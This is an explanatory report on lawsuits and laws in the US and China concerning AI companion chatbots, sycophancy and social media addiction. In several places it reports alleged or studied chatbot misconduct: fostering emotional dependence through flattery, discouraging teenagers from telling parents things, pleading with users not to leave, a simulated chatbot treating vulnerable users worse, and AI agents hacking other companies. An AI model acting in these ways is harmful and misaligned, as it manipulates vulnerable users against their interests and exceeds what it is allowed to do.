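*FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, notes that most AI mental health tools on offer fall outside FDA regulation. A company can avoid review by selling its chatbot for wellness or companionship. Replika's description in Apple's app store, which Tingley quotes, says it can "improve your mental well-being". Woebot's makers instead opened talks with the FDA, but the talks stalled while rivals released newer chatbots. Alison Darcy, the company's founder, told Tingley, "I think we made the wrong bet." She also blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting regulatory demands, according to *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025). Darcy is explaining her own company's failure, but the incentive she describes is real, because careful testing takes years and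 a company that makes no medical claims can skip it.

Some states have gone further than the FDA. In August 2025, Illinois passed a law that bars AI from conducting therapy or making treatment decisions, though licensed professionals may still use it for administrative work. The law regulates who provides therapy but doesn't limit prompts, hours of use or attachment. It also exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. Illinois residents who cannot get a therapy chatbot can therefore still confide in ChatGPT, which has no treatment plan or end date. Shastri (2025) reported on that year's state laws for the Associated Press and found that app developers, policymakers and mental health advocates agreed the patchwork of laws did not protect users well enough.

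The CHAT Act, a bill introduced in Congress, would classify software that mainly simulates "therapeutic communication" as a companion chatbot, according to the Congressional Research Service. A definition this broad could subject a hospital's app for depressed teenagers to rules written for virtual romantic partners.

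## Lawsuits and the company documents they disclosed

Social media and most chatbots reach the American public without any safety review, so people who think a product has harmed them go to court. Their lawsuits produce evidence that no survey or experiment can, because a judge can order a company to hand over its emails and internal research. Some parts of a court record deserve more trust than others. A complaint contains one side's allegations. An internal document shows what some employees knew or wanted when they wrote it. A civil verdict means that a jury heard both sides and found a claim more likely true than not. A settlement ends a case before anyone decides it, so it doesn't show whether the product caused the harm.

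Most of these suits rely on one or more of three legal theories. The first is defective design. Under California's rules, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits compared with safer designs the company could have used. The second is failure to warn, which applies when a company knew or should have known of a danger that users would not recognise, and did not tell them. The third is deceptive trade practice, or misleading consumers about a product. States often use it because they can usually seek penalties without proving that the product made any particular person ill.

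### A verdict in Los Angeles

The first social media addiction case to reach an American jury concerned a woman named Kaley, whom court papers call K.G.M. She said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She testified that she spent all day on social media and got an emotional "rush" from likes and notifications, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges in landmark social media*. In March 2026 the jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube were negligent in designing and operating their platforms and failed to warn users of the risks. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70%. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

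The companies blamed her family history, her learning disabilities and difficulties at home and school. They also argued that she had used the apps to cope with problems she already had. Meta said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause, though one testified that activity on the platforms could "make or break her mood". Jurors had to find only that the design was a substantial factor in her illness, not necessarily the only or main cause. They deliberated for more than 40 hours. Their verdict was not unanimous, but California does not require unanimity in civil cases.

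In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict. *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm that represents K.G.M., quotes her ruling that the evidence was "sufficient to support a finding" against Instagram's design. This means only that a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict, not that the jury was right. Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

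A second test case in Los Angeles will end without a verdict. Meta settled during jury selection, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*, and Snap settled after the trial began, according to Daily Maverick's *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026).

### New Mexico's two trials

New Mexico sued Meta for deceptive trade practices and for creating a public nuisance, a claim that states have also brought against opioid makers. A jury heard the deceptive practices claim, found 75,000 violations, and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Jurors had to count the people under 18 who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed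 them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The 75,000 is therefore an estimate of misinformed users and does not measure how many were addicted.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the nuisance claim without a jury. In August 2026, he found that Meta's platforms were "a significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers, but also that they provide a valuable service and that Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X share the blame. He ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million to address the harm, as Ortutay and Yu (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Other measures include warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, for users under 18, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that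 the judge refused the state's request to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms, which are the part of the product that adapts to each user.

The most specific evidence on cause came from Zachary Ward, an expert in health science. Ward estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Among children with at least one mental health concern, the share was 21%. These figures imply that about 48% of children had a concern and about 38% would have had one without social media. If distress roughly follows a bell curve, an average increase of about a quarter of a standard deviation would account for the difference.

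That is several times the improvement in mood found in trials around the 2020 election when people left Facebook or Instagram, which was about 0.06 standard deviations at most. The trials do not refute Ward's estimate, because the participants were adults who left one platform for a few weeks. But Ward relied partly on a single 2023 survey of students. Ward adjusted for other influences the survey recorded, but a single survey cannot show whether social media made children unhappy or unhappy children used it more. The judge's finding that Meta contributed to the crisis could be right even if the true figure is much lower than one in ten.

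### What Meta's employees wrote

The documents are stronger evidence of what Meta knew and wanted than of what its products did. The email in the first row below was an exhibit in a federal trial in Oakland, California, according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*. The documents in the other rows come from the New Mexico findings.

| Date | Document | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
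| 2016 | Email | Instagram's overall company goal was "teen time spent" |
| 2018 | Internal report | Autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications were "addictive-like" |
| May 2020 | "Teen Fundamentals" presentation | Fewer notifications lead to fewer sessions and less time spent; teenagers' attraction to novelty and reward makes them "very vulnerable" |
| August 2022 | "Late Night Use" presentation | 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed behaviours associated with problematic use; 7.4% used it at hours likely to displace sleep |
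| June 2023 | "Youth Well-being" presentation | The youngest users reported the most interference with their lives; engagement played an especially large part in ranking posts for teenagers |

Some people at Meta therefore wanted teenagers to spend more time on Instagram, and some knew that particular features could encourage compulsive use. Meta kept using those features. In the invented example of styles A and B, by contrast, the company never learned that it had created a habit. Meta may also have created habits by accident in this way. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, testified that Meta commonly judged changes by very short experiments, though it could have measured their long-term value to users.

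The documents do not establish how many teenagers were addicted. The 18.3% figure measures problematic use, which is not a diagnosis. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told the Los Angeles jury he does not accept that social media can cause clinical addiction (Ortutay, 2026). Someone can hold that view and still know that many users struggle to stop.

Lawyers also choose the most damaging lines from a very large number of documents. The Markup (2026) quotes a chat in which a Meta researcher allegedly wrote "IG is a drug" and said people were bingeing on Instagram so much that they could no longer feel reward. This resembles Robinson and Berridge's idea of wanting without liking, but it is a remark to a colleague, not a measurement. The "Reward Deficit Disorder" the researcher went on to mention is not in either diagnostic manual.

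One disclosed project did test cause and effect. In 2020, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied people who stopped using Facebook for a week, and found that they reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. School districts suing Meta allege that it shut the research down because of this result, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Meta has said that it stopped because the method was flawed. That objection has some basis, since people who know they have given up an app may report feeling better because they expect to. But academic trials with the same weakness also found a small benefit, and Meta could have run a better study if it doubted the method. Lawsuits like these also give other companies a reason not to study harm, since their research may be shown to a jury.

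### The settlement with 48 states

In the Oakland trial, which began on 18 August 2026, four states claimed that Meta had designed features to drive compulsive use by children and had misled families about the risks. Meta settled with them and 44 other states eight days later. *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states in trial over teen* (Buchanan, 2026) puts the maximum payment at $18 billion over ten years. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) gives up to $17 billion, and *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) gives a range of $12.2 billion to $17.1 billion. The difference from $18 billion may be a separate payment over Facebook's sharing of user data with companies such as Cambridge Analytica, which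 Minnesota counts in addition to its range.

Only the lower sum is certain. Meta will pay the rest if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar safety measures and together pay the same amount. Even the full $18 billion, spread over ten years, would cost Meta an average of $1.8 billion a year, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

The terms show what the states considered addictive. Meta must limit users under 18 to a combined two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook and block them from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these restrictions. Meta must also interrupt these users after 15 minutes of continuous use, hide like counts, stop notifications during school hours and offer a feed that does not adapt to the user. An independent auditor will assess whether the measures work. The judge approved the agreement on the day the parties filed it, according to PPC Land, but no court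 decided whether Meta's design had harmed anyone in those 48 states. Florida stayed out because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak, and New Mexico had already won its own case.

### The Setzer and Raine cases

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to her complaint, he wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of the app's characters and could not go a day without it. When his parents took away his phone, he looked for other devices he could use to reach the character. He lost sleep and gave up basketball. If these allegations are accurate, they describe emotional dependence and probably impaired control, which makes the case closer to addiction than most accounts researchers have collected.

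In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead, including defective design, failure to warn and deceptive trade practice. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether the law would offer a remedy, so the ruling did not determine why Sewell died. The defendants settled in January 2026, before the evidence was tested at trial.

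Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. A state measure on chatbots, Adam's Law, is now named after him. Adam had begun using ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it. The Raines allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster dependence through memory, human-like warmth and constant agreement. They later alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules for conversations about suicide, and that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day in April, the month he died.

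OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its response to the suit, it said that he had misused the product, that he had thought about suicide long before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. The increase in his use fits both accounts, because the chatbot could have deepened his despair or his despair could have led him to use it more. OpenAI released the update it has admitted was sycophantic about two weeks after Adam died, so that update doesn't help decide between them.

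### States against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws. They say that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and hold their attention, and that its compassion is a pretence. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to confide in it and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends the same things (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). If Arizona proves this, it would be evidence of a chatbot actively displacing human company. The suits also cover dangerous medical advice and AI agents that hacked into other companies, so the states could win without a finding about dependence.

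OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has protections for children, which it will keep improving, and shows break reminders during long use. It said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. These figures are evidence that the typical teenager is not hooked, but they provide little information about the few who might be. In OpenAI's own records of adult voice users, emotional use was concentrated in a small minority. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also use it for company, as Adam Raine did.

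According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and all the states' allegations may concern events before then. This timing may be the company's stronger point. The states doubt that the new version is safer, and Common Sense Media reported in October that some of its protections do not work as intended.

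### Is emotional dependence a product defect?

Plaintiffs in the chatbot cases argue that making lonely people need a product is itself a defect. The K.G.M. case does not go that far. The jury found negligence and failure to warn, and Judge Kuhl's ruling, as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, lists addiction among "plaintiff's harms". Addiction was thus the injury caused by faulty features such as infinite scroll.

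That is the better way to argue the chatbot cases too. Dependence is a state of the user, and the same chatbot can leave one person dependent and another bored. If causing attachment were enough to make a product defective, even Woebot, whose messages were pre-approved, would have been defective. The consumer expectations test wouldn't help much either, since people who download a virtual partner expect to grow fond of it. Tobacco offers a precedent. Under an influential 1965 summary of American product law, good tobacco was not unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking might be harmful. Later plaintiffs did better when they could show what cigarette companies had concealed.

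A claim about a specific feature is more promising because a court can compare the product with a safer design. A plaintiff whose companion app pressured users to stay could point to Flourish, which never did so in the farewell audit. A plaintiff could draw a similar comparison from Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, in which the friendlier versions of a chatbot increased attachment without being more helpful or improving emotional health.

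A company could answer that people found the friendly chatbots more engaging and likeable, which is a benefit, and that the trial found no damage to their health. Courts usually require an injury such as depression or self-harm, so a plaintiff who is dependent on a chatbot but otherwise well would probably struggle to win. A failure-to-warn claim avoids some of these difficulties because the plaintiff does not have to prove that a safer design was possible. But the plaintiff does have to show that a warning would have changed their decision, and someone told on the first day that the chatbot might become hard to give up could reasonably have used it anyway.

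### Immunity, free speech and cause

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* explains that K.G.M.'s lawyers avoided it by challenging infinite scroll, autoplay and the systems that keep serving more content, instead of any particular video or post. New Mexico used the same strategy and "deliberately did not sue Meta as a publisher", according to slides from the state's Department of Justice. Meta and Google also argued that the First Amendment protects their right to carry lawful speech. Judge Kuhl rejected both defences, reasoning that the harm came from the design "regardless of the content".

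The companies can now argue to the appeal court that infinite scroll holds people only because it delivers posts they want to see. This is a serious argument, because it is hard to say how much of the harm came from the scrolling and how much from the posts.

Chatbot companies are in nearly the opposite position. Section 230 protects them less, because a chatbot writes its own replies and the company cannot easily attribute them to someone else. (Character.AI can partly answer this, because users write the descriptions that many of its characters depend on.) The free speech defence may protect them more, because flattery consists of words, whereas autoplay is separate from any video. A court that calls flattery a design defect is penalising a company for what its chatbot wrote. Judge Conway declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is speech, and the settlement left the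 question open. A plaintiff can reduce the difficulty by pointing to how the company trained the model, for instance by rewarding it for users' approval or for longer conversations, because the company made that design decision before the chatbot wrote anything.

To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that this kind of product can cause such an injury and that it did so in this person. Chatbot logs are an unusual source of evidence on the second point because they record, with dates, what the user confided and how the chatbot answered. K.G.M.'s jury had to rely heavily on what she and her therapists remembered. Logs can show that a chatbot discouraged someone from talking to a parent, or that it repeatedly told them to seek help, but not what that person would have done without the chatbot.

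The companies themselves may hold the best evidence on the first question. Chai, for example, compared versions of its chatbot on different groups of users. A company that did this and also asked those users about loneliness or distress would know more than any outside expert about whether the chatbot caused it. A plaintiff's lawyers could demand the results.

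## China's rules on human-like AI services

Chinese regulators have told companies in advance what a companion chatbot may do, whereas American courts consider a product only after someone says it harmed them. China's Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, ban companies from inducing emotional dependence and require them to respond when a user shows signs of it.

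### From recommendation algorithms to companions

China restricted the hours children could spend on online games before it regulated software that adapts to its users. Rules on recommendation algorithms, issued in 2021 and in force since March 2022, bar companies from using models that induce addiction. As Singer and Sheehan explain in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (2026), a 2023 regulation on generative AI also called for action against addiction, but it gave no details and no enforcement followed. In September 2025, a Chinese standards body published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which named "addiction and dependence on anthropomorphic interaction AI products" as a risk. Chinese policy discussions of the subject often cite the case that Sewell Setzer's mother brought against Character.AI.

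The government also wants more companion AI. A State Council plan quoted in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* calls for developing it faster, and the Measures encourage its use in childcare and as company for older people.

Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people. This result fits the displacement theory, but a single survey cannot establish the cause.

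### What the final text requires

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft of the rules on 27 December 2025 and issued the final text with four other agencies on 10 April 2026. The Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 translated all 32 articles in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The rules cover AI services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to offer continuing emotional interaction to the public in China. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, provided these involve no such interaction.

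A general-purpose chatbot is therefore exempt when it answers questions, but perhaps not once a user starts treating it as a confidant. The legal commentator Zhang Ying doubts that regulators can draw the line by type of service, because products such as ChatGPT can also cause dependence (张 (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*). The doubt is reasonable, since most participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial who had used AI for company or support had done so with general-purpose chatbots.

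Providers must tell users that they are dealing with an AI. They must also remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. Article 18 applies this reminder to everyone, although Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes it as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence. The reminder would still miss dependent users who talk to a chatbot often but briefly.

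Article 10 requires providers to be able to warn of excessive dependence and to guide users on emotional boundaries. If a provider finds that a user is becoming over-dependent or addicted, it must remind them, with a pop-up or something equally noticeable, that an AI is generating the replies. The bonds people formed with Woebot, which openly presented itself as a robot, suggest that this is a weak remedy. If a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must try to calm them and encourage them to seek help. If a user faces a serious financial loss or clearly shows signs of self-harm, the provider must offer help and promptly contact their guardian or emergency contact.

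When a user asks to exit by clicking, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep them from leaving. This would outlaw most of the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps using when users say goodbye, if a message like "I think I'll log off now" counts as a request to exit.

Nobody under 18 may have a virtual partner or relative. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other service the Measures cover. Providers must take steps to identify minors and switch them to a "minor mode" with time limits and reminders of real life. In this mode, guardians can see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. For elderly users, providers must give guidance on healthy use, display prominent risk warnings and answer requests for help.

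A provider must also carry out a security assessment and send it to the provincial internet regulator when it launches a service, significantly changes one, or reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers how long people use the service, how old they are and how the provider handles crises. The Measures do not require anyone to publish these figures, which would be useful to researchers.

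### What changed between draft and final

The regulator relaxed several of the draft's most intrusive or expensive duties but added a ban on excessive flattery and a schedule of fines.

| Subject (draft article / final article) | Draft, December 2025 | Final, April 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope (2 / 2) | Any emotional interaction | Continuing emotional interaction; work and study tools excluded | Narrower |
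| Inducing dependence (7, 9 / 8, 10) | Not allowed as a design goal | Not allowed as a goal; also no excessive catering to users that induces dependence | Stricter |
| Assessing users (11 / 10, 13) | Assess emotions and degree of dependence | Identify safety risks; be able to warn of dependence | Softer |
| Response to dependence (11, 16 / 18) | "Necessary measures" to intervene, and an AI notice | An AI notice | Softer |
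| Suicide and self-harm (11 / 13) | A human takes over the chat; provider alerts contacts | Provider offers help and alerts contacts | Softer |
| Emergency contacts (11 / 12) | Required from minors and the elderly | Required from users in general, or a guardian's details instead | Wider |
| Minors (12 / 14) | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives; consent for other services only under 14 | Mixed |
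| The elderly (13 / 15) | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and warnings | Softer |
| Training on users' chats (15 / 16) | Separate consent for all chats | Separate consent for sensitive personal information | Softer |
| Long use (17 / 18) | Reminder to pause after two hours | Reminder to watch the time every two hours | Mixed |
| Exit (18 / 19) | Easy exit from companionship services | Easy exit from all covered services; no stalling | Stricter |
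| User numbers that trigger an assessment (21 / 22) | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly | The same | None |
| Penalties (29 / 30) | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension | The same, plus fines of up to 200,000 yuan | Stricter |

The change to the training data rule probably matters most to companies. Chinese AI companies commonly train on users' conversations unless the user opts out, and Geopolitechs warned that a consent rule would make such data almost impossible to obtain. Singer and Sheehan predicted that the regulator might soften the rule, and it did. Under the final text, a company can train its chatbot on its own logs, as Chai did, if it leaves out sensitive information or gets consent to use it. The company would then have to show that the chatbot did not induce dependence.

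Some of the deletions protect users. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum, whom Singer and Sheehan cite, had pointed out that a suicidal person could get worse if a stranger suddenly entered a conversation they thought was private. The draft would also have let guardians have a minor's chat history deleted. Geopolitechs gave the hypothetical example of a 16-year-old who loses years of conversations with their only confidant because a parent has decided they are addicted. The final text drops that power, along with the ban on imitating an elderly person's relatives, which would have prevented an elderly widow from talking to a chatbot modelled on her husband.

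The new ban on flattery is the Measures' most direct response to sycophancy, but translations of it differ. In the Japanese translation, a provider breaks the rule if it caters to users so much that it induces dependence and damages their real relationships. The English version in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) joins these elements with "or", which would make flattery an offence on its own. Under the Japanese version, a regulator would have to show that a user's friendships or family life had suffered, and the trials so far have found only small effects on such relationships.

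### Detecting dependence means watching people closely

The final text no longer orders providers to assess each user's emotions and dependence. In practice, they still have to, because they cannot warn users about dependence without looking for it. Checking when and how long people use a chatbot is less intrusive than reading their messages, but these records do not show whether a user is dependent or just enthusiastic. Messages are better evidence, for example when someone writes that they cannot sleep when the service is down. However, finding the few users who write such things requires software to scan everyone's conversations, including the most private ones.

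Like OpenAI's search for attached users, such software would miss some real cases and raise some false alarms. A user wrongly flagged as dependent would only see an irritating pop-up, but a false alarm about suicide could lead the company to call a woman's husband about a conversation in which she was complaining about him.

Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute of AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, told Southern Metropolis Daily that companies have no measurable standard for what counts as inducing addiction or for when a user's emotions require a human to step in (南都N视频's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026)). Technical standards may eventually provide one. For the draft, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed that a conversation should count as emotional interaction if it met two of three tests: the AI is recognising emotions, the results affect its replies, and it writes in a structured,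 empathetic style. Under that proposal, a work assistant would become subject to the rules if it began checking its users for distress and adjusting its replies.

The Measures require providers to protect privacy while identifying risks. Providers must encrypt conversations, let users delete them and, unless the law provides otherwise, get clear consent before sharing them. But the Measures set no limit on how long a company may keep its conclusion that a user is dependent, and they give the user no specific right to see or challenge it. Such a conclusion could also be commercially useful. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, a chatbot that could tell which users were vulnerable learned to treat them worse. The ban on inducing dependence covers that conduct, but Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, says private one-to-one chats are especially hard to supervise and the effect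 of the rules is unknown (宋 and 温 (2026), in *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*).

The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the Measures define vulnerable groups too simply and should take mental state into account. This criticism is fair, since a lonely 40-year-old gets no special protection. But to offer that protection, a company would have to learn more about its users, including who is lonely or ill.

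A less intrusive rule would rely more on measures that protect dependent users without anyone having to identify them, such as an easy exit, a ban on pleading with users to stay, and limits on flattery. Monitoring is easier to justify for suicide, where a missed case can be fatal, than for dependence, where the company's only prescribed response is a notice.

### What companies did

Some of the largest companies withdrew the features most likely to fall under the rules. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, and Alibaba's, Qwen, had let users create "agents" with a fixed name, personality and tone to serve as tutors, assistants or lovers. Chen's *Are we human?* (2026) reports that Doubao announced on 3 July that its agents would go offline on 15 July because of "product function adjustments", and that Qwen followed a day later. Tencent had removed a similar feature from its chatbot, Yuanbao, on 30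 June. Xue attributes the withdrawals to the cost of compliance and uncertainty about what counts as emotional. Zhang Linghan adds that the platforms could not check every agent their users had made, so they closed the whole feature, although the rules never covered agents that only look things up or write documents.

Some users suffered the same sort of sudden loss as Replika's customers had in 2023. *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026), an article in China News Weekly (中国新闻周刊), describes a woman who cried when she saw Doubao's notice, after a year and a half with an agent based on a television character. Another woman had made an agent with the cloned voice of her boyfriend, who died in a road accident in late June. Four days after finishing it, she learned that it would disappear, and felt she had lost him again. The Measures require advance notice of a closure but do not set its length, and Doubao gave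 12 days.

According to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*, Doubao gave users three months to transfer their data to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, and several other chatbot services reported an influx of users and began checking identity documents. Reporters for the overseas edition of People's Daily found that companion apps including EVE and MoMood now asked adults for their name, identity number and an emergency contact, and that some platforms locked minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. (人民日报海外版's *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026)). These checks may keep children from using virtual romantic partners, but they also link adults' intimate conversations to their legal identities.

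Enforcement has focused more on sexual content than on dependence. In May, before the Measures took effect, officials in Hangzhou had the companion app EchoMe taken down after Southern Metropolis Daily found that several such apps had sexualised characters and a youth mode that users could skip. In July, the national regulator began a four-month campaign to protect minors online. Its targets include AI characters that produce suggestive material. The newspaper found that another app had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters after 15 July, including one described as a 16-year-old girl.

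No fines under the Measures appear to have been reported. The maximum fine, 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), applies only when a violation has endangered someone's life or health and caused harm. For a company the size of ByteDance, an order to stop offering the service would be a more serious penalty than the fine.

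## American state laws on chatbots and addictive features

The first American state laws on chatbots, in 2025, mostly required notices. In 2026, California and New York passed laws that restrict how a chatbot may treat anyone under 18, whether or not they are dependent on it, so companies have to find out which users are under 18. China has ordered companies to warn users who become over-dependent, but no American state has done so.

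### Notices every three hours

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires companies to tell every user, adults included, that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear when an interaction begins, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while it continues. It does not have to suggest a break. The chatbot must also have a protocol for spotting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that breaks the law, but users cannot sue, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

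The law covers a narrow range of products. New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) counts a system as an AI companion only if it is designed to simulate a lasting relationship in all three of these ways: remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help are exempt. The makers of a general-purpose chatbot could argue that it falls outside the definition or within the exemption, although most people who use AI for company seem to use such chatbots. The three-hour rule for notices is also vague. Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* points out that the law does not explain when one interaction ends and another begins. It is therefore unclear whether someone who closes the app after two hours and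 50 minutes and reopens it ten minutes later is due a notice.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's first companion law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243), on 13 October 2025. Its definition is wider, covering any chatbot that gives human-like, adaptive replies and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", unless people use it only for purposes such as customer service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. This gives companies a reason not to ask users' ages. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

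An earlier draft of SB 243 was more ambitious. An automated summary of that draft in BillTrack50's *CA SB243* (2025) mentions a duty to prevent unpredictable rewards that might encourage excessive use, which would have applied Skinner's findings directly. The enacted text has no such rule. Legislators also replaced independent audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters over the changes, according to a California Legislature analysis.

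In the same year Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of behaviour such as encouraging self-harm. Few companies could have ruled out such behaviour, because nobody can fully predict what a language model will write. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, Newsom objected to preparing young people for AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether" and promised another bill. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then proposed a ballot measure with OpenAI. They halted it after child safety groups and others argued that the legislature should write the rules, and the legislature based its next bill partly on the measure.

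### Adam's Law

That bill, SB 1119, became Adam's Law when Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. Before a company releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, it must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. A company that admits users under 18 must also start them on settings that only a parent can change. These settings turn off notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. A child with no linked parent account cannot have the limits lifted.

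The time limits survived from the version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2026. The enacted text differs from it in other ways:

| Subject | Bill in July 2026 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Time limits | One hour per conversation; two hours a day | One hour per continuous session; two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots |
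| Notifications | Off during certain hours | Off |
| Earlier conversations | Company deletes them within 48 hours | Company may store them, but the chatbot's memory is off |
| Flattery | No "excessively sycophantic" replies | No "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" |
| Independent audits | Every year | First due by January 2029 for existing chatbots, then every two years; companies with revenue under $500 million exempt until 2032 |
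| Audit data for researchers | Yes, anonymised | No such right |
| Damages for families | Actual and punitive | Actual; no mention of punitive damages |

The July bill defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of optimising engagement, and called it excessive if it was likely to impair the user's autonomy. A prosecutor would have needed evidence about both engagement and autonomy. Under the enacted flattery rule, a transcript might be enough. But the enacted rule addresses praise, which is only one part of sycophancy; a chatbot can, for example, tell a teenager they were right to cut off a friend without praising them.

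Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, claiming a special understanding of the child, simulating romantic interest, or asking for purchases to continue the relationship. The chatbot must not discourage breaks or suggest that the child needs to return often. That rule covers most of the tactics in De Freitas and colleagues' farewell audit, such as begging the user to stay. It may not cover the most effective one, a hint that the chatbot has "one more thing" to say, because the hint doesn't openly discourage the child from leaving.

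The time limits have gaps too. The two-hour limit applies to each company separately, so a child using apps from three companies could talk to chatbots for six hours a day. The law sets no minimum break between one-hour sessions.

Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, including the three-hour break reminder. It sets no later date for the deletion, which would therefore normally take effect on 1 January 2027, but the replacement safeguards start on 1 July. Read literally, the law leaves California with no required break reminder for children in the first half of 2027. Children denied such protections can also no longer claim SB 243's minimum payment of $1,000. Under Adam's Law, a family must show actual harm, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to "serious emotional distress". A teenager who feels unable to do without a chatbot but is otherwise well would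 probably not qualify. Public prosecutors don't have to show harm, and can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

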